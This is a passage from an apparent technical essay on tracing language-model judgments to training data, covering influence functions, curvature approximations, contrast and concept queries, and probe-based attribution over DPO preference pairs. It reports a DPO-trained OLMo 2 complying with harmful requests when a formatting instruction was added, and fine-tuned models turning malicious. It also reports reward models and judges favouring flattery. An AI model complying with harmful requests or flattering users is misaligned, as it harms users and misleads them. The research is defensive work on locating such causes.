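Without the Hessian, A would score 2 and B would score 1, reversing the ranking. A's gradient is twice as large as B's, but the rest of the data constrains the model weight A affects four times as strongly as the one B affects. Deleting A would therefore move its weight half as far as deleting B would move the other.

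### Shortcuts for large models

Sindlinger and colleagues worked with models of around $10^8$ weights, whose Hessian would have around $10^{16}$ entries. Nobody can store that matrix, let alone invert it. They compared three substitutes. In each case they first compressed every gradient with a random projection, which shortens it to a manageable list of numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients. They also rescaled the gradients to the same length, so that a few examples with huge gradients couldn't top every list. (In the two-weight example, rescaling turns the uncorrected scores into a tie at 0.71, while the corrected ones become 0.45 for A and 0.89 for B.)

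*Gradient similarity*, or GradSim, leaves the Hessian out. An example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's. This takes by far the least compute, but it makes the error in the two-weight example whenever curvature differs between directions.

*TrackStar* estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. It averages the products of gradient components over the training examples, then discounts directions in which gradients are generally large. It does the same with the query gradients, so what all the queries have in common counts for less.

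*K-FAC* approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs, and K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full block of the Hessian would have about 348 billion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two 768-by-768 matrices. *EK-FAC* makes another pass through the data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC and K-FAC ranked examples almost identically, so they used K-FAC for their main tests.

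### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and which one a training run ends up near depends on the starting weights. Developers also usually stop training before it settles. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did the same when they applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

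These repairs change what the score means. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence scores and actual retraining into five parts. Most of it came from three of them:

- Retraining starts from the initial weights, whereas the formula describes small movements around the finished ones.
- Damping penalizes movement away from the finished weights.
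- If training stopped early, retraining without an example also gives the model time to learn more from everything else.

The approximations in the calculation itself, which treats the response as a straight line and solves for the inverse only roughly, contributed much less.

What the repaired formula does estimate, according to Bae and colleagues, is the *proximal Bregman response function*. It gives the weights

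$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{n}L(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ is the finished model, $f$ its predictions, and $D$ a measure of how far the new predictions stray from the old ones. The middle term rewards a worse fit to example $z$, and the last keeps the weights close to where they were. In other words, the finished model partly unlearns one document while otherwise behaving as it did.

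Bae and colleagues tested this on five small image classifiers, deleting 20 random training examples for each, one at a time. The correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining from the initial weights ranged from -0.55 to 0.45 across the networks. The correlation between influence scores and the proximal Bregman response function ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate this function, rather than the effects of retraining that people had assumed they estimated.

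A high influence score shows that the finished model's verdict is sensitive to how well the model fits the document. The document may also be a training cause of the verdict, but establishing that requires retraining the model without the document and comparing the results.

### Following the whole training run

Another family of methods drops the assumption of a finished minimum and follows the training run step by step. Suppose the model saw document $z$ at step $t^*$ of a run that lasted $T$ steps. Leaving $z$ out of that one update would have shifted the weights slightly, and every later update would have carried the shift forward in altered form. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, write the resulting change in the query's loss as

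$$\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(\theta_T, q)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(\theta_{t^*}, z),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $H_t$ is the curvature at that step.

Because of the product in the middle, an example's effect depends on when it appeared in training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the two-weight model from before, each later step multiplies a shift in the first weight by 0.6 and a shift in the second by 0.9. After ten steps, 0.6% of the first shift remains, compared with 35% of the second. If both documents came early in the run, A's effect would have almost vanished. The ordinary influence formula uses only the final weights, so a document gets the same score whether it appeared early or late in training.

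Researchers call this *unrolling* the training run. SOURCE, a method from 2024, approximates the calculation to make it practical. MAGIC saves the state of the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) at every step, then works backwards through the full run. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because neither scales well to a large number of queries.

Most unrolling methods introduce their own error by assuming plain gradient descent, whereas developers train nearly all current models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each step. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared its estimates, and those of the plain gradient descent version, with the true effects, which they measured by rerunning training with one example left out of one update. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the AdamW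 version raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step's response as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. The estimate is therefore close to its worst for an essay on Epicurus from early in pretraining, and fairly good for a fine-tuning example from the last hundred steps.

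### Choosing what to query

The discussion so far has assumed that the query is already chosen. For judgments, the choice of query probably matters more than any other, because an influence function will rank training examples for any query, including one that doesn't capture the behaviour of interest.

In the simplest query, an investigator gives the model the argument about the dead promisee and estimates which training documents lowered the loss on the answer "sound". From some of them, the model will have learned that philosophers assess arguments in these terms, or that a short verdict belongs at this point in a reply. These documents also make "unsound" more likely, so they explain why the model gave a verdict but not why the verdict was "sound".

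A contrast removes much of this shared influence. With two opposed answers $s^+$ and $s^-$, the score becomes

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-).$$

Documents that support both answers equally drop out. Pages about sound engineering might not, because they could favour one of the two words for reasons unrelated to arguments. Repeating the query with other labels, such as "yes" and "no", would therefore be wise.

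Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, compare a right sentence with a wrong one and average over many such pairs. The margin $m$ is the log-probability of the right sentence minus that of the wrong one, and their query is the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, so a pair on which the model is undecided ($m = 0$) gets a weight of 0.5, and one on which it is confidently right ($m = 3$) gets only 0.05. Applied to a set of arguments, the same query would concentrate on those where the model's verdict could easily have gone the other way.

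The last option is to query something inside the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that no single answer captures a trait such as sycophancy, since a sycophantic reply can take countless forms. They first find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. Then they replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the activation along that direction:

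$$I_v(z) = \nabla f_v(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $f_v(x)$ measures how strongly the prompt $x$ activates direction $v$.

In their main experiments, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were benign and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes or abnormal opinions. Training on such data can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or the lowest scores, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how "evil" the retrained models' answers were. Querying the concept worked better than querying an answer on every dataset. They also report largely similar results when the trait was sycophancy.

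One of their queries shows where the difference comes from. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function gave the most weight to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence gave the most weight to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of which came from the malicious half of the dataset.

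Kowal and colleagues also tried measuring how strongly each training example activates the "evil" direction, which doesn't require gradients with respect to the weights. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function. It gave the best results of all the methods on a real collection of assistant conversations. But it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on thousands of them makes a model more evil.

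A concept query needs a direction for a suspected trait, which is a drawback for an investigator who doesn't yet know what caused a judgment. The query will rank the training data by that trait whether or not the trait affected the verdict. Querying "sycophancy" about the dead promisee will return flattering examples even if the model's verdict came from Epicurus. The contrast between "sound" and "unsound" is more neutral because it doesn't assume a particular cause.

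### A test in which the source is known

For years, researchers mostly judged influence functions by whether the top-ranked documents looked relevant. Grosse and colleagues looked through such documents and found that surface features of the text drove much of the signal. Later work on facts gave mixed results. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than BM25, a word-matching search method, at finding documents that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. But a document can state a fact without having taught it to the model, so these results don't settle whether the rankings were wrong.

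Sindlinger and colleagues first set out to establish which training sentences a model's judgment depended on. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and separated the sentences that had it from the rest of the corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences. If the full model preferred the correct answer on a test item and the reduced model didn't, the removed sentences accounted for the difference. They then computed influence scores and checked whether the top-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

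The models were of the GPT-2 type and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, so even the largest run used about a thousandth as much text as Olmo 3. The grammatical properties were:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself")
- certain questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative context ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore")

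For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and required the model to rank the right answer first under three wordings.

Checking that the model had learned each property from the removed data proved essential. For words like "anymore", removal cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Removal had much less effect on facts. The model trained on Wikipedia knew 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and removing the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Only 261 facts went from known to unknown. A few went from unknown to known, such as the capital of the Czech Republic, because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" once it was gone from the text.

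The main measure was the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the removed property. These are the results for the contrast query, with the largest grammar model and the two models used for facts:

| Property | Best influence method | Share of its top ten with the property | BM25 word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | K-FAC | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | K-FAC | Up to 51% | About equal |
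| Words like "anymore" | K-FAC | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and open-licence corpus | TrackStar | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | 26% | Lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three methods, so the curvature correction matters in practice. K-FAC was close to TrackStar on facts, which makes K-FAC the safest choice overall.

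BM25 scores perfectly on reflexives because a search for "himself" finds sentences with "himself". It scores poorly on facts partly because of how the test works. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so a contrast based on matching words picks out sentences with "France" and ignores "Paris". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences against the correct statement alone, BM25 did substantially better. The table therefore doesn't show that influence functions are better than word search at finding facts.

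They also checked whether the influence methods worked without the contrast. For "there", questions and facts, querying the correct sentence alone gave rankings fairly similar to those with the contrast. For reflexives and words like "anymore", this didn't work well enough. This is a guess by analogy, but verdicts seem closer to the second group, because "sound" and "unsound" fit the same sentence and differ only in whether the context supports them.

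These figures call for caution because Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, ranked a sample of about five million sentences instead of the full corpus, and used filters that missed some sentences with the property. They also chose properties that plausibly depend on particular examples, which should have made the task easier.

### When the evidence is indirect

Many of the sentences counted as misses in this test were relevant in some other way. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact contained only one of its two names, and 19% contained both. Some misses look like flaws in the method. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the rescaling of gradients, which gives a single name a lot of weight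 in a very short text.

Dai and colleagues retrained models on a large scale to test whether the indirect sentences really contributed. They first trained five small models, of about 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again. For comparison, they removed the same number of random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

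Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the sentences influential for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on any other. The largest losses generally came on phenomena that the models had barely learned, so the upper end of the range deserves less weight than the median.

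This partly answers the worry that Bae and colleagues raised. Scores that poorly predict the effect of deleting one example may still pick out, from millions of sentences, a group whose removal matters. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as the finished model's sensitivity, but they used retraining to show that the ranking could also find such a group.

Direct evidence made up 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one grammatical phenomenon, and under 19% for each of the other 14. The influential sentences resembled the phenomenon more in grammatical structure than in wording. If arguments behave like grammar, much of what led a model to accept the conclusion about the dead may come from texts that never mention death, such as legal writing in which a wrong always has a victim. Corpus counts would miss these texts. But readers would also find a list of them hard to interpret,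 and might dismiss a correct attribution because the documents look irrelevant.

### Different methods, different suspects

If two methods produce different lists of documents, at least one list may be useless for finding the cause. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, while others compared texts by the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Scores agreed moderately between methods of the same kind, but little between methods of different kinds. Agreement between different kinds depended on the task but hardly varied across models.

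Schoenegger and Roth also drew random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of the two another method would rank higher. They think agreement on such comparisons explains why earlier studies found different kinds of method about equally useful. Any of the methods may work well enough for choosing between two batches of training data, but the choice of method matters more for identifying the documents behind a model's judgment, because that requires the top of the full ranking to be right.

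Different implementations of the same method can rank training examples differently. Grosse and colleagues handle queries in batches and compress their gradients to save memory. Sindlinger and colleagues compared this version of K-FAC with two that use random projections and found rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. The batched version still found almost as many relevant sentences as the best version, within 6 percentage points, so the versions were apparently finding different ones. The check covered only 16 pairs of queries per phenomenon, but it suggests treating the documents in a top ten as interchangeable samples from a larger group.

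### Why deleting one example is a poor definition of a cause

Even a method that gave the exact effect of deleting any single document would underestimate the combined effect of redundant pages. Suppose a model's log-odds for "sound" equal the natural logarithm of the number of pages that endorse the Epicurean claim, and there are 4,000 such pages. Deleting one lowers the log-odds by 0.00025, and these 4,000 individual effects add up to 1. But deleting all the pages except one would lower the log-odds by 8.3, which takes the model from near certainty to even odds.

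Influence functions have the same problem because they extrapolate from a tiny change. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation's error rose sharply as they removed more examples at once. Chance differences between training runs can also hide the effect of deleting a single document.

Deleting examples is also only one way to change the training data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit that a question has no known answer. They used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, selected 2.5% of the data from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained the models with those examples changed. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but rewriting the answers, to teach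 the models either to abstain or to answer regardless, moved their behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and much further than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

So the ranking did identify examples that mattered, even though removing them had little effect. One plausible reason is that other examples influenced the model in the same way and made up for the loss, whereas a rewritten example pushes the model in the opposite direction. When investigating a bad judgment, it is therefore useful to consider the effect of rewriting the examples as well as removing them. But even if rewriting them would change the judgment, that doesn't establish that the original examples caused the original judgment, since rewriting adds a new influence as well as removing an old one.

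Kowal and colleagues got clear effects from deletion, but their datasets were half malicious and they removed large parts of them, so a ranking that separated the halves even roughly was bound to help. Luo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning data, where the relevant examples are few and mixed with everything else. A developer investigating an unexplained verdict is more likely to face data like this. The same difficulty arises with preference data, where each example is a pair of answers.

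### A moral subject without a moral verdict

None of these experiments queried a model's verdict on a moral question or an argument's quality. The closest study is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026). It examined 125 Wikipedia edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and related subjects. Gnauck belongs to the group.

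Brazilek and colleagues first paired 36 of the group's passages with other passages from the same articles and ran TrackStar on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The group's passages made up 68% of the top five for questions about animal welfare and 52%, roughly chance, for other questions about the same companies and people. They then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 118 of the group's passages mixed with 118 random pieces of Wikipedia, and ran MAGIC. The ten most influential documents for the welfare questions all came from the group in each of five random orderings of the data.

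This shows that the methods can pick out text on the right topic. It can't show much about values, because the queries asked for facts, such as what a supermarket's animal welfare policy is. The comparison texts in the MAGIC experiment were about other subjects, so welfare passages by an industry lobbyist might have scored just as highly. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no welfare text from other authors, and that they measured how well the model predicts text rather than what a chatbot says. Their retraining check is similarly limited, because it showed only that fine-tuning on the group's passages made the model better at predicting welfare text. The abstract calls that text held-out, but the methods section describes testing each model on the same two sets of passages used for training.

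The choice of query may have determined which kind of passage ranked highest. The top edits in the MAGIC experiment gave concrete, dated details, such as a commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027, while scorecards and brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) measured behaviour instead, by training models on text about animal welfare in different styles and examining how they then reasoned about the subject. Evaluative and moralizing language shifted the models more than concrete description did. These results are compatible, because concrete details help a model predict the answer to a factual question, while assertions of value may do more to change its verdicts. But a campaigner, or a developer looking for the source of a bias, could pick the wrong documents by relying on the loss for factual questions.

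Repeating the test by Sindlinger and colleagues with a real moral judgment would be hard. The test requires a property that particular training examples carry and that a filter can find, and a view about wronging the dead may meet neither condition. An experimenter could instead invent a moral principle and write a few hundred documents defending it. They could then train one model with the documents and one without, confirm that only the first applies the principle to new cases, and check whether influence scores for its verdicts identify the planted documents. Success would show that the method can work on a judgment that comes from a small set of documents seen recently in training. Tracing a judgment that a model absorbed from scattered text early in pretraining would still be much harder.

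## Tracing behaviour to preference data

A preference example contains a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Suppose the chosen answer warmly tells a user that her argument is sound. If the rejected answer gives the same verdict rudely, the pair trains the model to be polite. If the rejected answer is just as warm but says that philosophers dispute a premise, the pair trains the model to call the argument sound. The chosen answer is the same in both pairs, so a method that scores single answers can't distinguish the two pairs.

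Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) sets out, it simply makes each demonstrated answer more probable. DPO works on a difference. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the log-probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers. For one pair, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the gradient of the DPO loss as

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla s^+ - \nabla s^-\big).$$

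Here $\Delta$ is the gap between $s^+$ and $s^-$ minus the same gap in a frozen reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer sets. Opening words that the two answers share cancel out in the last bracket, so the model learns only from what follows the first difference. The factor $1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as the model learns the pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 once $\Delta$ reaches 20.

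*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares 21 preference datasets and finds that models performed better after training when the chosen answers were much better than the rejected ones, though the benefit levelled off beyond a certain gap. Some datasets improved the model less than the size of their gap predicted. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes earlier work for treating quality as a property of the data alone, since a pair's usefulness also depends on the model, the training settings and the objective.

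Attribution therefore has to score each pair as a unit, for a particular model. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) does this by estimating each pair's value during DPO and dropping pairs with negative values. Some of its experiments corrupt 20% or 40% of the pairs by mismatching answers or swapping labels. But the paper measures success by how well the model predicts preferences in general, whereas someone investigating a bad judgment needs to know which pairs produced it.

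### Matching a change in behaviour to a pair

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compare differences with differences. They start with a prompt $p$ that two checkpoints answer differently. The SFT checkpoint gives the answer $r_0$, and the DPO checkpoint gives $r_1$. They feed both answers through the SFT checkpoint, average the activations at one layer over the words of each answer, and subtract:

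$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(p, r_1) - \bar{a}(p, r_0).$$

This *behaviour-change vector* points from the old behaviour towards the new one. Each preference pair gets a *datapoint vector* in the same way, from its chosen answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$:

$$\mathbf{v}_d = \bar{a}(p_d, r^+) - \bar{a}(p_d, r^-).$$

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they are opposed.

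Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and that DPO made the model much more compliant and slightly wordier, giving a behaviour-change vector of $(3, 1)$. A pair whose chosen answer complies and whose rejected answer refuses, with vector $(2, 0)$, scores 0.95. A pair whose chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, with vector $(0, 4)$, scores 0.32. Swapping the labels of the first pair reverses its vector and changes its score to -0.95. The score is a cosine, so it doesn't depend on the vector's magnitude, and a pair with vector $(0.02, 0)$, whose answers barely differ, also scores 0.95.

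Xiao and Aranguri take every activation from the SFT checkpoint, even for answers that the DPO checkpoint wrote, so that all the vectors are in the same space. They also tried taking the new answer's activations from the DPO checkpoint, but the resulting vector was less effective at inducing the behaviour.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Their main experiment used OLMo 2 7B, whose DPO set has 378,341 pairs. To build this set, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one graded highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest.

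Xiao and Aranguri computed the similarities between random user prompts and random preference pairs, without choosing a behaviour in advance, then grouped prompts and pairs that had similar patterns of scores. One group contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint fulfilled. They then found that the DPO checkpoint complied with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, but refused almost all of the same requests without it.

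To isolate this behaviour, they generated 8,000 prompts and kept 150 that led to harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the added instruction. They averaged the 150 behaviour-change vectors into a single *probing vector*. Adding this vector to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% with the instruction, but had little effect without it. The vector therefore captured the behaviour, but this doesn't show which preference pairs caused it.

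Retraining can show that. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by their similarity to the probing vector, removed the top-ranked ones or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They compared this ranking with a random one, with LESS (a gradient-based method that estimates influence) and with a language-model judge that rated how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. Without any change to the data, 7.63% of answers to 120 test prompts were harmful. The table gives the percentage after each change:

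| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the probing vector, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful-response rate by about 63%. Swapping their labels cut it by 78%. In many of these pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these preferences, so the harmful behaviour is an artifact of preference training, and researchers have tested its cause by retraining.

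Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 35%, so part of the 78% may come from scrambling labels in general. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, although there was no obvious reason for this to have an effect. The study's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The probing vector's 0.75-point lead over the judge after removing 30,000 pairs could be chance. Its 3.8-point lead over random removal is much less likely to be chance.

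When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, LESS and the judge both did better than the probing vector. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes a noisy guide further down the ranking, while similarity in activations remains useful there.

Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probing vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the vector, for which Xiao and Aranguri sampled about 3.2 million answers (100 to each of the 8,000 prompts, with and without the added instruction, from both checkpoints). The low price therefore matters most to a developer who already has clear examples of the behaviour.

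They also looked for the models whose answers had introduced the problem. For each ranking, they found the four source models with the largest share of their chosen answers near the top, and removed every pair containing an answer from any of them. The probing vector's ranking gave four models from the InternLM and Gemma families, and removing their pairs lowered the harmful-response rate to 2.33%. A variant that scored each pair by its best match among the 150 separate vectors gave a slightly different four, and lowered the rate to 1.17%. But the judge's ranking gave four entirely different models, and removing their pairs still lowered the rate to 3.03%. These results don't identify one group of models as the source. The experiment also didn't test removing four models picked at random, and the probing vector's four had supplied more than a quarter of all the chosen answers.

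### Would it work for a judgment?

The OLMo 2 result shows only that the method can trace compliance with a request to preference data, and compliance is not a judgment. An investigator could apply the same steps to the argument about the dead promisee, with the DPO checkpoint's answer, "sound", as $r_1$ and the SFT checkpoint's answer, "philosophers dispute the premises", as $r_0$, though there are reasons to expect a weaker result.

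A refusal and a harmful answer differ in nearly every sentence, but two assessments of an argument may share most of their wording and differ in the verdict. Averaging activations over the whole answer could then make the difference in verdict hard to distinguish from small changes in tone. An investigator could instead average over the verdict alone, or use pairs of answers that differ only in the verdict.

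The harmful pairs in OLMo 2 were also plainly wrong to anyone who read them. If a model learned to approve of arguments by training on 20,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was slightly more encouraging, a reader might find nothing objectionable in any of them. The retraining test would still work, but the investigator would have less reason to suspect those pairs before running it.

The method also requires the model's behaviour to change between the checkpoints. If the SFT checkpoint already classified the argument as sound, there is no behaviour-change vector to compute, and the cause must lie earlier in training.

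The behaviour closest to a judgment in the study appeared in OLMo 3 7B. The same clustering produced a group in which the model seemed to be learning to state criteria for an answer and then apply them throughout its reasoning. Xiao and Aranguri's retraining covered only a single behaviour in one model, and they didn't retrain OLMo 3 to test which pairs taught it to use criteria this way.

### Projecting data onto a trait

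The probing vector comes from an observed change in behaviour. Investigators who already suspect a trait, such as sycophancy, can instead start from the trait by using *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. It obtains answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtracts the second group's average activations from the first group's. The difference is a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the model's activations.

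To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the method has the model write its own answer $y'$, then computes the *projection difference*:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\left[\bar{a}(x, y) - \bar{a}(x, y')\right].$$

The subtraction matters because an example can teach a model only what it doesn't already do. If the training answer flatters the user only as much as the model already would, the score is close to zero. For a preference pair, it would make more sense to subtract the rejected answer, as Xiao and Aranguri do.

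The projection difference needs only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset before training on it. Kowal and colleagues found that scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, about an eighth of the time an influence function needed. They also showed what the faster method leaves out, by deriving it from their own concept-based influence score in three steps. They ignored curvature, then ignored how the weights connect the training text to the test prompt, and finally replaced the training gradient with a difference in activations. The resulting formula doesn't include the test prompt, so a training example gets the same sycophancy score whether the user asks about promises to the dead or the boiling point of water. The score therefore can't explain why a model flattered the user about one and not the other.

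A high projection therefore shows that an example resembles a trait, but not that it caused the trait. Kowal and colleagues note that the projection doesn't account for what would happen if the example were missing. If thousands of other examples teach the same thing, an example could project strongly without being a training cause. The direction may also mix sycophancy with ordinary warmth, in which case kind but honest answers would also score highly. In Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests, projection scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but were less reliable than influence functions when it didn't.

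*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) also found that a direction related to a behaviour poorly predicted which of a model's answers DPO would change, although it used test items rather than training examples. Given one item whose answer flipped and one whose answer didn't, projection onto the direction ranked them correctly about 64% of the time. The base model's preference between the answers did so about 72% of the time, and adding the projection to it made almost no difference.

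### Length, lists and flattery

The clusters in OLMo 2 included some ordinary artifacts as well as harmful compliance. The DPO checkpoint used about six times as many bold markers as the SFT checkpoint, and its answers to short greetings averaged 34 tokens instead of 20. In the preference pairs most similar to these changes, the chosen answers had bold headings or extra offers of help. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed that both changes were real but didn't retrain the model without the pairs, so similarity is the only evidence linking these changes to the data.

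Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied such artifacts in reward models, which score answers. They looked at five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or excessive agreement, and vagueness. Longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model that prefers them may not be favouring length itself. To isolate each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites removes much of the effect of rewriting itself. They did this for 100 questions per feature and had three people choose between the versions.

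Across the five features, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. The reward models nearly always preferred lists, but people preferred them too, so in this case the models had learned a real preference of their raters.

All four reward models had trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. This imbalance in jargon is small compared with the reward models' preference for it. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and at -0.12 with people's choices. Training may have amplified a slight imbalance in the data, or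 part of the reward models' preference may have come from their base models.

To correct the bias, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. This shows that preference data can change these biases, but, as with rewritten fine-tuning examples, it doesn't show that the original imbalance caused them. A better test of the cause would be to train a reward model from scratch on a version of Skywork with the imbalance removed.

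Flattery is the hardest of the five to trace to this dataset. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose those answers even less often, which raised their disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%. Three commercial models acting as judges instead chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that flattery may come from raters who preferred agreement, but the training data of those three models isn't public.

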